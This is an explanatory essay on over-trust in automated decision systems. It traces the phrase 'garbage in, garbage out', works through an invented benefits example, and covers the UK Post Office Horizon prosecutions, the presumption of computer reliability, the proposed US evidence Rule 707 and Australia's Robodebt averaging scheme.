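# Delegating judgement to automated rule systems: the "garbage in, gospel out" problem and the case for human accountability

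## What is the "garbage in, gospel out" problem?

"Garbage in, gospel out" is the habit of treating a computer's output as true because a computer produced it, regardless of the quality of the input. The phrase plays on an older programmers' saying, "garbage in, garbage out" (GIGO), which means that bad input gives bad output. Courts, agencies and companies now rely on automated decision systems, meaning software whose output decides, or largely decides, what happens to a person or a claim. These systems calculate benefits and taxes, flag suspected fraud and release payments under contracts. All of them are sometimes wrong. An error is a nuisance if someone notices it in time, but it does serious damage when everyone treats the output as settled and the person affected has to prove the machine wrong.

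### Where the phrase comes from

The idea is older than electronic computers. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculating engines in nineteenth-century England, recalled being asked twice whether the right answers would come out if someone put the wrong figures in. He could not work out what confusion had prompted the question. Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* begins its history of the idea with Babbage's account, though the phrase "garbage in, garbage out" came about a century later.

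The earliest printed use of "garbage in, garbage out" (GIGO) found so far seems to be in The Hammond Times, an Indiana newspaper, of 10 November 1957. Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) reprints the article, in which William Mellin, an Army programmer, explains the phrase as trade slang and does not claim to have invented it. Mellin was talking about programs, though most people now take GIGO to be about data. "If the programmer made mistakes the machine will make mistakes," he told the reporter, and it cannot correct them because it cannot think for itself.

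Shapiro (2006), in *Antedatings in the Yale Book of Quotations*, found that a consultant had used the phrase in a business journal in 1959. *GIGO (1961)*, a posting to a linguists' mailing list, quotes a vice admiral as saying in July 1961 that a system is only as good as the men who operate it. On 1 April 1963, several newspapers ran an Associated Press story by Raymond Crowley about the tax service's new computer in West Virginia. World Wide Words' *Garbage in, garbage out* gives that story as its first example, but Crowley was already calling the phrase "an adage of computer men".

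The phrase is usually attributed to George Fuechsel, who taught IBM's customers to use the 305 RAMAC, an early business computer. The attribution rests on Fuechsel's own memory. In a 2004 blog comment, he wrote that he thought he had come up with the phrase in 1958 or 1959 and had told friends and family so ever since, but he asked, "Did I?" He may have come up with it independently, but the Hammond article shows that he was not first. Atlas Obscura traced how his uncertain recollection came to be cited as fact. In August 2007 an anonymous editor added to Wikipedia, without a source, that Fuechsel had started the phrase, and another editor asked for a citation. About three years later a printed book told the same story, and in 2011 Wikipedia cited that book as the source. By 2016 at least five books had repeated the claim.

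People also used the saying early on as an excuse. In December 1961, W. E. Patton complained to the Los Angeles Times that data processing people had coined "Gigo" to defend their position. He argued that a proper system should cover input, processing and output, with controls to make sure the result was right. Patton had a point, because "garbage in" puts the fault on whoever supplied the input, and a designer who knows that bad input will arrive has some duty to plan for it.

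"Garbage in, gospel out" is a sardonic comment on excessive trust in "computerized" data, according to the *GIGO* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. The phrase was in print by 1969. In *Technology and Society*, Cornelius Gallagher (1969), a congressman from New Jersey, gave the standard meaning of GIGO, "garbage in, garbage out", and then said he wanted to "disabuse non-professionals of the notion that it really means, Garbage in, gospel out". He had chaired hearings on computers and privacy during the fight over a national data center, a plan to pool federal statistics. *A Study of the Movement for A National Statistical Data Center (1960-1967)* (Yorsz, 1976) recounts how congressional investigations and public criticism stopped the plan. The National Library of Medicine's online exhibition *Promising Future, Complex Past* attributes the quotation to a congressional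 report, but the library's own catalogue lists it as a speech in the Congressional Record, so it was Gallagher's own warning rather than a committee's finding. Whether he coined the phrase is unknown.

A Washington Post column that July, *The 'Mysterious' Computer Will Not Abet Witch-Hunts* (1969), described the same habit. It said that people who already believed too readily in print gave printouts even more credit, and would continue to as long as the computer remained mysterious. It added that the mystery also made the computer a convenient scapegoat for human wrongs. An office can do both, citing the computer as its reason for believing a figure and then blaming it when the figure turns out to be false.

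### Valid steps, false premises

In an invented example, a city pays a $400 winter heating grant. Under its ordinance, a household qualifies if its current monthly income, not counting child support, is below $2,000. A program takes in employers' wage records, calculates each applicant's income and sends out decision letters. Ana Ruiz, a cleaner, earns $1,800 a month and receives another $300 in child support for her son. She qualifies, but her letter says that her income is above the limit.

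Logicians call an argument valid when the conclusion follows from the premises, so that if the premises are true the conclusion cannot be false. They call it sound when it is valid and the premises really are true. The refusal of Ruiz's claim amounts to an argument with three premises:

1. The wage records correctly state what Ruiz earned.
2. The office's formula, applied to correct records, gives her current monthly income.
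3. A household for which the formula gives $2,000 or more does not qualify under the ordinance.

The formula gives a figure above $2,000, so Ruiz does not qualify. A program that runs perfectly guarantees that the conclusion follows from the premises, (P1 and P2 and P3) → C, but not that P1, P2 or P3 is true. A thousand runs on the same record will give the same answer, and that consistency feels like confirmation, but it is no evidence that the premises are true. A correct result does not prove much either, because a badly wrong formula would still have been right to refuse Ruiz if she had earned $5,000 a month.

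### Four places where the error can enter

Ruiz's letter could have come from any of four mistakes, and its wording would have been the same each time.

The data may be wrong. For example, a payroll clerk at her employer types $2,800 instead of $1,800, and everything after that works as it should. This is what most people now mean by GIGO.

The records can also be right and the rule bad. Officials have decided to estimate current income by dividing last year's earnings by twelve. Ruiz earned $2,400 a month until her employer cut her hours at the end of October, then $1,800 a month for the last two months of the year. Her earnings for the year were $27,600, so the formula gives $2,300 a month. The figures and arithmetic are correct, but she doesn't earn $2,300 a month now. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on similar averaging to raise debts against people on welfare.

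Suppose the office has a better rule, which is to add up the last three months' wages and divide by three. The programmer's loop starts one month too early, so it adds up four months' wages and still divides by three. With wages of $1,800 a month, the total is $7,200 and the result is $2,400. The mistake is in the code that expresses the rule. All three premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them, so the argument is invalid. Mellin described this kind of failure in 1957.

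The last possibility is that the rule does not match the law. Officials tell the programmer to count all the money that comes into the household, and the program correctly adds $1,800 and $300 to get $2,100. But the ordinance excludes child support, so $2,100 is the household's total income and not the figure the ordinance requires.

The distinction between a bad rule and a bad fit is not perfectly sharp, since dividing last year's income by twelve also fits poorly with an ordinance about current income. But the two mistakes take different knowledge to spot. Any accountant could tell the city that last year's average misstates a cleaner's present wage, while only someone who has read the ordinance would object to how child support was treated.

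The distinction matters because the mistakes spread differently. A mistyped wage usually hurts one applicant, while a bad formula, a faulty loop or a misread ordinance hurts everyone in the same position every time the program runs. Word Histories also records a longer acronym, GIGOAMS, for "garbage in, garbage out, at machine speed", which a science writer at The Cincinnati Enquirer reported in 1964. When a clerk misreads the ordinance, colleagues may read it differently and their disagreement can expose the mistake, but a single program has no colleagues who might reach a different answer.

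### Evidence, advice and decision

The city could use the same program in three ways. The program could supply evidence by printing Ruiz's earnings, which an official weighs against her pay slips before deciding. It could advise by showing "refuse" on the screen, and an official either signs or does not. Or it could decide, in which case the letter goes out without any person making a choice.

Only the last of these formally looks like a decision by a machine. But evidence can settle a case by itself if nobody can dispute it. Suppose Ruiz appeals, and the tribunal applies a presumption of computer reliability, the legal rule that a computer is assumed to have worked properly unless someone produces evidence that it did not. Any such evidence is inside a system she cannot inspect, so although a person would sign the ruling, it would depend entirely on the printout. British courts convicted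 Post Office branch managers in a similar way, based on shortfalls that came from a faulty accounting system.

Advice turns into a decision less visibly. Suppose an official has 150 files a day, which allows about three minutes for each, and must give written reasons for overruling the system's recommendation but not for accepting it. The official will soon follow the recommendations without being ordered to. Psychologists call people's tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for themselves "automation bias", and these working conditions reward it.

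An outsider can learn little from the software's label, such as "decision support". It is more useful to ask how often officials depart from the output and what other information they have. If an official has signed ten thousand recommendations and changed none, either the program is extraordinarily good or the official is not deciding anything.

### Written rules and learned models

Ruiz's case so far involves rule-executing software, which applies rules that people fixed in advance. Developers instead train a learned model on many past examples, using a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs match those examples well. If the city trained one on ten years of grant files, the model might give Ruiz a 30% chance of qualifying, and the city might refuse everyone below 50%. Nobody would have written a formula for that estimate, and there might be none that anyone could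 read out to her. Language models, which are also learned models, can give reasons in words, but those reasons may not match the computation that produced the answer.

Some worries therefore apply mainly to one kind of system. A patient auditor can trace the $2,400 back to the faulty loop in a rule-executing program, but may find no such line of code in a learned model, which gives only a probable answer even when its input is perfect. A rule-executing program, however, sends a case its designers never imagined down whichever branch happens to fit. Mellin's remark about machines that cannot correct mistakes is also dated. A current language model might well notice that a $2,800 record conflicts with a stack of $1,800 pay slips and flag it, though someone still has to act on the flag.

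Other problems affect both rule-executing programs and learned models. A wrong wage record causes errors in either. Either can also misapply the law, but this is harder to see in a learned model. If clerks spent ten years wrongly counting child support, the model will learn the practice from their files, and no one will have written the mistake down. The "gospel" half of the problem concerns what people do with an output, so it does not depend on the technology. Many real systems will combine both kinds of system, for instance by using a language model to extract figures from pay slips and a rule-executing program to apply the limit.

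### Who can reopen the result, and who answers for it

Final authority is the power to settle a dispute so that no one else may reconsider whether the result was right, even if they may review whether the procedure was followed. A program that sends Ruiz her refusal has decided her claim, but it lacks final authority if a tribunal can look at her income afresh. It would have final authority if the ordinance made the program's figure conclusive and let a judge check only whether the city had run the program. The case is less clear if an appeal costs more than the $400 at stake, because hardly anyone will appeal and the result will stand whatever the ordinance provides.

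That is why the definition of contestability requires that an affected person be able in practice to learn the grounds of a decision, challenge it and have it changed. Early versions of the idea date from the 1970s. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Automated Personal Data Systems advised the US health department, and the foreword to its 1973 report called more centralized record keeping a double-edged sword that could base decisions about citizens on accurate and current information but demanded a hard look at due process. In 1976 Creative Computing, a magazine for computer enthusiasts, listed recommendations common to American, English and Canadian studies: people should have access to the information about them, be able to find out how it is used and be able to correct it.

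Those rights would have only partly helped Ruiz. She could have had the $2,800 corrected, and she might have found out about the division by twelve. But a right to correct one's record addresses only errors in the data. It would not have helped in the versions of her case where the record was correct and the error lay in a formula, a loop or a misreading of the ordinance.

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear consequences if it was wrong. Liability is the narrower, legal responsibility to compensate for harm or be punished for it. Often one exists without the other. The head of the grants office might have to explain the refusals to the city council, and lose the job over them, without being legally liable. The contractor that wrote the faulty loop might owe the city damages but owe Ruiz neither compensation nor an explanation. Ruiz could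 also win her appeal and get her $400 without anyone answering for the mistake, in which case the loop may still be running.

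## How did courts come to convict people on faulty computer records?

Between 2000 and 2013 the British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran its branches because its accounting system, Horizon, showed that money was missing, often when none was. Most of the accused were subpostmasters, self-employed people who ran a branch under contract, usually alongside a shop. Horizon kept the accounts by following programmed rules, and courts treated those accounts as proof that somebody had taken the money.

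Horizon grew out of a failed plan to pay welfare benefits by card. *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) traces it to a contract won in 1996 by ICL, a computer company later absorbed into Fujitsu. The benefits project collapsed in 1999, and the Post Office and ICL reused the work to automate branches. Peter Fraser, the High Court judge who heard the subpostmasters' claim against the Post Office, put Horizon's load at about six million transactions a day but described its calculations as essentially arithmetic. The hard part was getting every transaction from thousands of branches into the accounts exactly once, even if a terminal or phone line failed.

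### From the counter to the courtroom

A customer buys a book of stamps for £8.40. The clerk enters the sale, and Horizon adds £8.40 to the branch's cash figure and takes one book off its stock. At the end of each trading period, the subpostmaster counts the cash and stock and types in the totals, and Horizon compares them with its own. Suppose a fault has added a £2,000 receipt that never happened. The drawer holds £10,000 but Horizon's total is £12,000, so the screen shows a shortfall of £2,000.

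The older standard contract made subpostmasters responsible for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, and the Post Office treated practically every shortfall as such a loss. To start the next trading period, a subpostmaster had to accept Horizon's figure and either pay the difference or arrange to settle it later. The screen offered no option to dispute it. Many people paid out of their savings. Others entered a cash count that matched Horizon's figure and hoped the error would correct itself, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting even if no money was missing.

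Post Office auditors eventually visited the branch and counted the cash. In England and Wales the Post Office could bring its own prosecutions, so it acted as victim, investigator and prosecutor in the same case. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Wyn Williams, prosecutors used Horizon data to prove that a branch had actually lost money, then argued that only theft, fraud or false accounting by the accused could explain the loss. The public prosecuting authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland did much the same. Prosecutors throughout the UK asserted or implied that the data was wholly reliable.

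Nobody had shown that the first half of that argument was true and money was missing. If £2,000 really had gone from a locked drawer, the second half would be reasonable, because the person with the key would need to explain the loss.

### What bookkeeping catches and what it misses

Double-entry bookkeeping helps accountants catch some false entries. Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert witness, explained it to the court with the example of a farmer who buys a sheep for five shillings. The farmer's list of money goes down by five shillings and the value of the list of sheep goes up by five, so the total of the two lists stays the same. If the farmer gets one of the two entries wrong, the total changes, which reveals the mistake without anyone having to count the sheep.

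The method catches a wrong figure in one column but not a complete transaction entered twice, because each copy balances. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, a screen failed to clear after a clerk accepted a delivery of £8,000 in cash. Each further press of the key recorded the delivery again, so Horizon entered it four times and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

Somebody has to count the cash in the drawer to expose an error like that, and the branches did count it. But when the count doesn't match the accounts, either cash is missing or the accounts are wrong. Worden told the court that an accounting system exists to track external reality, so people must check it against the physical cash from time to time. The Post Office instead used the accounts to test the person holding the cash.

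### The Callendar Square fault

One of Horizon's best-known faults is named after the branch in Callendar Square, Falkirk, where it came to light in 2005. In the version of Horizon then in use, each counter terminal kept its own copy of the branch's transactions. The messaging program Riposte copied every new entry from one terminal to the others and to the central computers. To write to its store, Riposte needed a lock, which stops two processes from changing the same data at once. Sometimes a terminal waited for a lock that was never released. It kept working and its screen looked normal, but it had stopped exchanging entries with the other terminals.

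The trouble came when a branch moved cash between its stock units, the separate tills into which it divides its cash and stock. Take an invented transfer of £3,000 from till A to till B:

1. A clerk books £3,000 out of till A.
2. At terminal 1, the clerk accepts the £3,000 into till B.
3. Terminal 2 never receives that entry, so it still lists the transfer as waiting.
4. Someone at terminal 2 accepts the £3,000 into till B again.

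Once the copying resumes, the accounts contain one deduction of £3,000 and two additions of £3,000, so Horizon shows the branch holding £3,000 more than it ever had. When the subpostmaster counts the cash, the branch looks £3,000 short.

In this case the entries no longer cancelled out. The lock failure left error messages in the system's logs, so support staff at Fujitsu could find the fault if they looked, but the subpostmaster saw only the shortfall. Anne Chambers, of Fujitsu's support team, wrote in a February 2006 email that the problem had been around for years and affected a number of sites most weeks. Fujitsu released a fix that year, more than six years after Horizon began to reach branches.

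Callendar Square was one of 29 alleged bugs on a list that the two sides' experts drew up for the court. The experts agreed only that there was strong evidence that between 12 and 29 of them had caused lasting errors in branch accounts. The list includes cash deliveries that Horizon recorded twice, transactions that went wrong when a terminal recovered from a crash, errors in foreign currency, and "phantom" sales that no clerk remembered making. In the suspense account bug, old entries from 14 branches reappeared in later years' accounts. The judge did not accept the whole list and found that some items had no effect on branch accounts, but a defendant needed only one bug that had affected their own branch.

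### The rule that Parliament repealed

England and Wales once had a rule aimed at this problem. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party could rely on a computer-produced document at trial only if it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. It also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any malfunction had not affected the document.

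The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) recounts the repeal of section 69. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal the section without replacing it, and Parliament did so in an Act of 1999. From 2000 the courts fell back on the common law presumption that computers are reliable, which left it to the defence to raise any doubt.

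The Commission had practical reasons. Section 69 required assurances about a computer from people who might have only a printout from it. The section also let defendants raise technical objections. Drivers accused of drink-driving had argued all the way to the House of Lords over a breath-testing machine whose clock was wrong, although the clock did not affect the alcohol reading.

But the Commission also relied on a mistaken view of how computers fail. James Christie, a software tester and former IT auditor, went back to the Commission's sources and concluded that it had misunderstood or misrepresented them. Paul Marshall, a barrister who has represented subpostmasters, calls the Commission's view a "colossal" error. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* gives his account of the fallacy, which combines the beliefs that operators can see most computer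 errors and that operators' own input causes most of them. Callendar Square contradicts both beliefs, because the clerk at terminal 2 saw an ordinary pending transfer and followed the prompt on the screen.

According to Solicitors Journal, the Post Office had argued for the change when the Commission consulted on it. The Post Office first prosecuted people using Horizon data in 2000, the year the presumption took effect.

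### Why a subpostmaster could not rebut the presumption

According to the Ministry of Justice, if a defendant can show that the software may not have been working correctly, the presumption that it was no longer holds and the prosecution must prove it. The defendant does not have to find the bug, but does need evidence that the software may have been faulty, and subpostmasters had almost none.

Fujitsu kept a detailed audit record of branch transactions, the error messages from each terminal, and a Known Error Log in which its support staff described faults and workarounds. Subpostmasters could not see any of these records. The Post Office could request audit data from Fujitsu, paying extra above an annual quota, but in some cases it prosecuted without doing so. Defendants who asked for the logs had to give a reason for suspecting a fault, but the information they needed to do so was in those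 logs.

Seema Misra, who ran the branch at West Byfleet in Surrey, got further than most defendants in challenging Horizon. At her trial in 2010 she had her own expert, Charles McLachlan, who knew about the Callendar Square fault. The prosecution answered that a Fujitsu engineer had found no sign of it at her branch. McLachlan could suggest how Horizon might have failed, but could not show that it had failed at West Byfleet. The jury convicted Misra of stealing about £74,000, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. In the same period, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss a different bug. Their notes listed the risks if that bug became widely known, including its possible effect on court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data.

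The Post Office's general answer to doubts was that Horizon was robust, since it worked in thousands of branches every day. It did mostly work, but that proves much less than it seems to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12,000 branches use the system, and that in one year 60 of them suffer a false shortfall while another 60 lose money to a thief. The software has produced correct accounts for 99.5% of branches. But investigators visit only the 120 branches with shortfalls, and in half of those nobody has stolen anything:

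P(false shortfall | shortfall) = 60 / (60 + 60) = 50%.

A court that relies only on the figure "99.5% reliable" is judging the defendant's branch by how the system performs across all branches, even though the case was brought because something unusual happened at that branch.

### Would section 69 have saved them?

Repealing section 69 certainly made it easier to prosecute the subpostmasters, but there is reason to doubt that the old rule would have stopped the prosecutions. Critics of the presumption sometimes write as though the repeal caused the convictions, and Solicitors Journal calls the change fatal for the subpostmasters.

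Section 69 had never been hard to satisfy. In 1993, in a case where a store detective had vouched for the tills, the House of Lords held that a witness familiar with a computer could give the necessary assurance without being an expert. The Post Office could easily have found someone to vouch for Horizon. Long after Parliament had repealed section 69, Fujitsu employees went on signing statements for prosecutions, and those statements closely followed its wording.

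Before the repeal, in the 1990s, some branches used an earlier Post Office program named Capture. In *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*, Flinders describes the case of Patricia Owen, who pleaded not guilty to stealing £6,000. A court at Canterbury convicted her in 1998, while section 69 was still in force, and gave her a suspended sentence. Forensic investigators reported in 2024 that Capture had a "reasonable likelihood" of having caused shortfalls. Owen died in 2003, and in February 2026 her family was still waiting for the Court of Appeal to decide her case. Section 69 did not prevent her conviction, but one case cannot settle the matter, particularly without a record of what the prosecution told the court about Capture.

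The better argument for a rule like section 69 is that it makes someone answer under oath whether the system was working. The prosecutor has to ask the supplier, and a supplier's witness who gives a false assurance can be cross-examined about it. The presumption let everyone skip this step. Neither rule does much against an organisation that knows about the faults and keeps quiet. According to Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025), the ministry cautioned that new evidence rules would not deal with deliberate failures to disclose, which is what happened in the Post Office cases.

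### What the court and the Inquiry found

The subpostmasters obtained the logs by suing. Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster from Wales, led about 555 claimants in *Bates v Post Office*. Even then, the Post Office at first resisted handing over the Known Error Log. In March 2019 the judge ruled on the contracts and rejected the Post Office's view that a shortfall shown on Horizon was enough to make a subpostmaster liable.

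The Horizon Issues judgment followed on 16 December 2019. The judge found that bugs could create false shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times. He considered the original Horizon, in use until 2010, "not remotely robust". Its replacement was better but still had a significant number of bugs, though he regarded the version in use from 2017 as far more robust. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. He compared the Post Office's refusal to accept the evidence to insisting that the earth is flat.

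Criminal courts then began to overturn the convictions. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 in one judgment, including Misra's. It held that the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure had made a fair trial impossible and that bringing the prosecutions at all had been an affront to justice.

Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report, published in July 2025, deals mainly with the harm to those affected and with compensation, but its opening pages also say that some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the launch that Horizon could produce false data. A number of Post Office employees, senior and junior, knew or should have known the same about the original system. Yet for practical purposes the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The Inquiry has left the supporting evidence for later volumes, and the law bars it from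 deciding whether anyone is criminally or civilly liable. It also questions the judge's view of today's version, which evidence from Fujitsu and current postmasters suggests may be less robust than he thought.

There is no single figure for how many people the courts wrongly convicted. The Inquiry refers to many hundreds convicted and many thousands held responsible for losses that never happened. Solicitors Journal counts more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. Flinders reports that in May 2024 the government introduced legislation to quash about 900 convictions together, after more than 100 people had won individual appeals. Lloyd, in *Post Office scandal*, a Press Association report of October 2026, puts the number wrongly prosecuted at around 1,000. Much of the difference probably comes from whether a count includes cases that other prosecutors brought. The larger figures are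 consistent with each other, since the Inquiry thinks that courts acquitted about 7.5% of those prosecuted, which would mean 925 convictions from 1,000 prosecutions. By June 2025 there were about 10,000 eligible claimants in the compensation schemes, most of whom had never faced a criminal charge.

### Where to draw the line in England

In January 2025 the ministry asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. Sarah Sackman, then a justice minister, summed up the existing law as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise. In Computer Weekly's *Government calls for expert views on computer evidence*, Jo Hamilton, a subpostmaster who had been convicted of false accounting, argued that the prosecution should have to prove that the computer was working, rather than the accused having to prove that it wasn't. Stephen Mason, who co-edited the standard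 practitioners' text on electronic evidence and has campaigned against the presumption, called the review overdue.

The Ministry of Justice is concerned about volume, because fraud and rape cases contain a lot of digital material and courts handle driving offences in bulk using readings from devices. It warns that if Parliament simply restored section 69, the rule could now cover every text message, email chain and social media post. A prosecutor would then need a witness to confirm that a phone was working properly before showing the jury a threat the defendant had sent from it.

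It therefore proposed to separate evidence that software *generates* from evidence that a device merely *records*.

| Reform would cover | Reform would leave out |
|---|---|
| Accounting programs such as Horizon | Text messages, emails and social media posts |
| Automated fraud or plagiarism detection | Digital photographs and video |
| Automated reports built from entries on handheld devices, for example in hospitals | Breathalyser readouts |
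| | Reports of data extracted from mobile phones |

The aim is sensible, but some examples don't fit the ministry's test well. A breathalyser's software calculates a number from a sensor's signal rather than recording one that already exists in the driver's breath. A phone extraction report is also the work of a program, which finds, decodes and arranges the data. The Callendar Square fault creates the opposite problem. Horizon is on the list of systems to be covered, yet its arithmetic was fine. It failed to copy an entry from one terminal to another, and copying sounds a lot like recording. The ministry seems to have sorted the examples partly by how many routine prosecutions depend on them, which is a fair concern but not the test it announced.

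Marshall, Mason, Christie and several computer scientists had already suggested a way round the definition in a 2021 paper. They proposed that the party relying on computer evidence should first disclose the system's known defects, error logs and audits, and how the supplier manages changes. The party would have to prove that the evidence was reliable only if this material raised a real doubt. Most drink-driving cases would not require that proof. A Horizon defendant would have received the Known Error Log as part of the initial disclosure. The proposal's weakness is that it relies on the organisation to hand over an honest log, but a specific duty to produce a named document is harder to evade than a general duty to disclose whatever might help the defence.

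The call for evidence closed on 15 April 2025, and the ministry promised a summary of the responses "in due course". Its page still carried that promise in September 2026, and the ministry appears not to have replied by early December. The Starmer government, which opened the review, has since left office, and the presumption is still the law. When the review opened, James Arbuthnot, a peer who has campaigned for subpostmasters for nearly two decades, said ministers would have to do more than ask for evidence.

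### The proposed American rule

American federal courts, by contrast, require anyone who offers the output of a process or system to produce evidence that it gives an accurate result, though the threshold is low and a written certificate can often meet it. Expert witnesses face a tougher test under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires their opinions to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. A party can avoid that test by offering the machine's conclusion without an expert, either directly or through an employee who merely "pressed the button", as Furman (2026) puts it in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*.

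The committee that drafts these rules, chaired by Judge Jesse Furman, responded by proposing a new Rule 707. It would apply the Rule 702 tests to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert witness, if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony from a human. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Department of Justice against, and took comments from August 2025 to February 2026. Trial lawyers objected that the wording could cover location data and surveillance footage that courts admit every day. Others feared that only rich litigants could afford the experts. Some commentators saw no problem yet to solve, but the American Civil Liberties Union replied that prosecutors were already using such evidence.

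In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule. The redraft covers only "artificial intelligence", requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced its result, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The accompanying note lists factors for a judge to consider, including whether anyone can audit or reproduce the output and whether the opponent has had enough information about how the system works. It also suggests telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable simply because a machine produced it, which is close to the reverse of the English presumption.

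Yet the redraft might not help an American defendant in a subpostmaster's position. It defines artificial intelligence as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and a program that adds up a till's takings arguably does none of these. A cash balance may not count as expert opinion either, so the original wording might also have missed it. Both drafts target software that draws conclusions, but people went to prison because of the records Horizon kept. Where the rule did apply, the note would let a party rely on validation studies showing a low error rate. Horizon's supporters could have cited a very low rate across six million transactions a day, but that would not have shown what had happened at any one branch.

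Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks the gap is real but narrow. In the abstract of a forthcoming article, posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he observes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Bellin looks to the rule against hearsay, which restricts the use of statements made outside court. Furman's committee had doubted that this rule would apply, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

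Bellin's abstract also says the proposed rule did not survive public comment. That is true of the published text, but the committee has kept the redraft under study. The redraft would need a new round of public comment before it could go forward, and the senior rules committee did not change its status in June 2026. On 15 October the drafters heard from outside experts in Boston, where panellists struggled to separate AI output from "ordinary uses of software", according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). On 3 November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

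## What happens when the rule in the software is itself wrong?

Horizon showed false shortfalls because its software had faults. Australia's Robodebt scheme could turn a correct tax record into a false debt even when the software worked as designed, because officials had given the software an unlawful rule. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits through its Centrelink program, ran a largely automated search for people it had overpaid in earlier years.

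In June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a settlement with the scheme's victims. The judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), found that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government had no legal basis to claim the first total, but some of these people did owe money. The settlement has a category for those whose recalculated debts equalled or exceeded what the government had taken.

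### How income averaging worked

People on benefits reported their earnings each fortnight, and the more they earned in a fortnight, the less benefit they received. Employers reported each worker's pay to the tax office only as a total for a period, and they could give that period as the whole financial year. Robodebt's program compared the two sets of records. If they differed and the recipient did not clear up the difference, the program spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period and recalculated the benefit as if the person had earned that amount in each one.

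In a simplified example, a warehouse worker earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, A$13,000 in all, and claims no benefit. The job then ends, and for the next 13 fortnights the worker claims benefit and truthfully reports zero income. Suppose the first A$150 of income in a fortnight does not affect the benefit, and every dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents.

| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
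|---|---|---|
| Claiming benefit? | No | Yes |
| Real income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Real overpayment per fortnight | None | A$0 |
| Overpayment according to the program | None | A$175 |

The program divides A$13,000 by 26 and gets A$500. It then works out the debt:

(A$500 − A$150) × 0.5 = A$175 per fortnight

A$175 × 13 = A$2,275

The worker owes nothing, but the program has assigned half the wages to months when the worker earned nothing. With the 10% penalty the department often added, the bill would be A$2,502.50.

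A Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported on the scheme in July 2023. According to its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Social Security Act 1991 based entitlement on actual fortnightly income so that people would get help in fortnights when they earned little or nothing. Averaging therefore defeated the purpose of the benefit as well as misstating people's income.

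Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight of the period. If the warehouse worker had earned A$500 a fortnight all year while claiming benefit and reporting none of it, the program would have calculated the overpayment exactly. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned steadily over dates that precisely matched the employer's.

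The method can also err in the recipient's favour. Suppose the worker had claimed benefit for all 26 fortnights and hidden the A$13,000. Each of the 13 working fortnights should have cut the benefit by A$425, so the real overpayment is A$5,525. Averaging gives only 26 × A$175 = A$4,550, because it applies the A$150 allowance in 13 fortnights when there was no income to exempt. Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, reported that the department had not modelled how many debts were too high or too low, so it did not know whether it was overestimating or underestimating debts overall.

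Richard Glenn, then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, investigated complaints about federal agencies, and two in his report closely resemble the warehouse example. "Mr S" had worked irregular shifts as a security guard and said he had claimed benefit only when he was out of work. Asked to confirm his income on the website, he did so because the annual figure was right. The program then billed him A$3,777.43. "Ms H" had left her job in November 2010 and claimed benefit afterwards, but her employer's record covered the whole year, so the program attributed wages to months after she had left and calculated a debt of A$5,874.53. The department eventually cut both debts to zero.

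Steady earnings are uncommon among the people the scheme pursued. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote a report for the Royal Commission, observes in Austaxpolicy that steady earnings are unlikely for people outside standard full-time work, especially students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. In 2017, Whiteford had warned about averaging. He told ANU Reporter, in *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, that he had thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

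The program also had ordinary bugs. It sometimes counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Even if programmers had fixed every such bug, the warehouse worker would still have received a bill for A$2,275.

### How a missing reply became a debt

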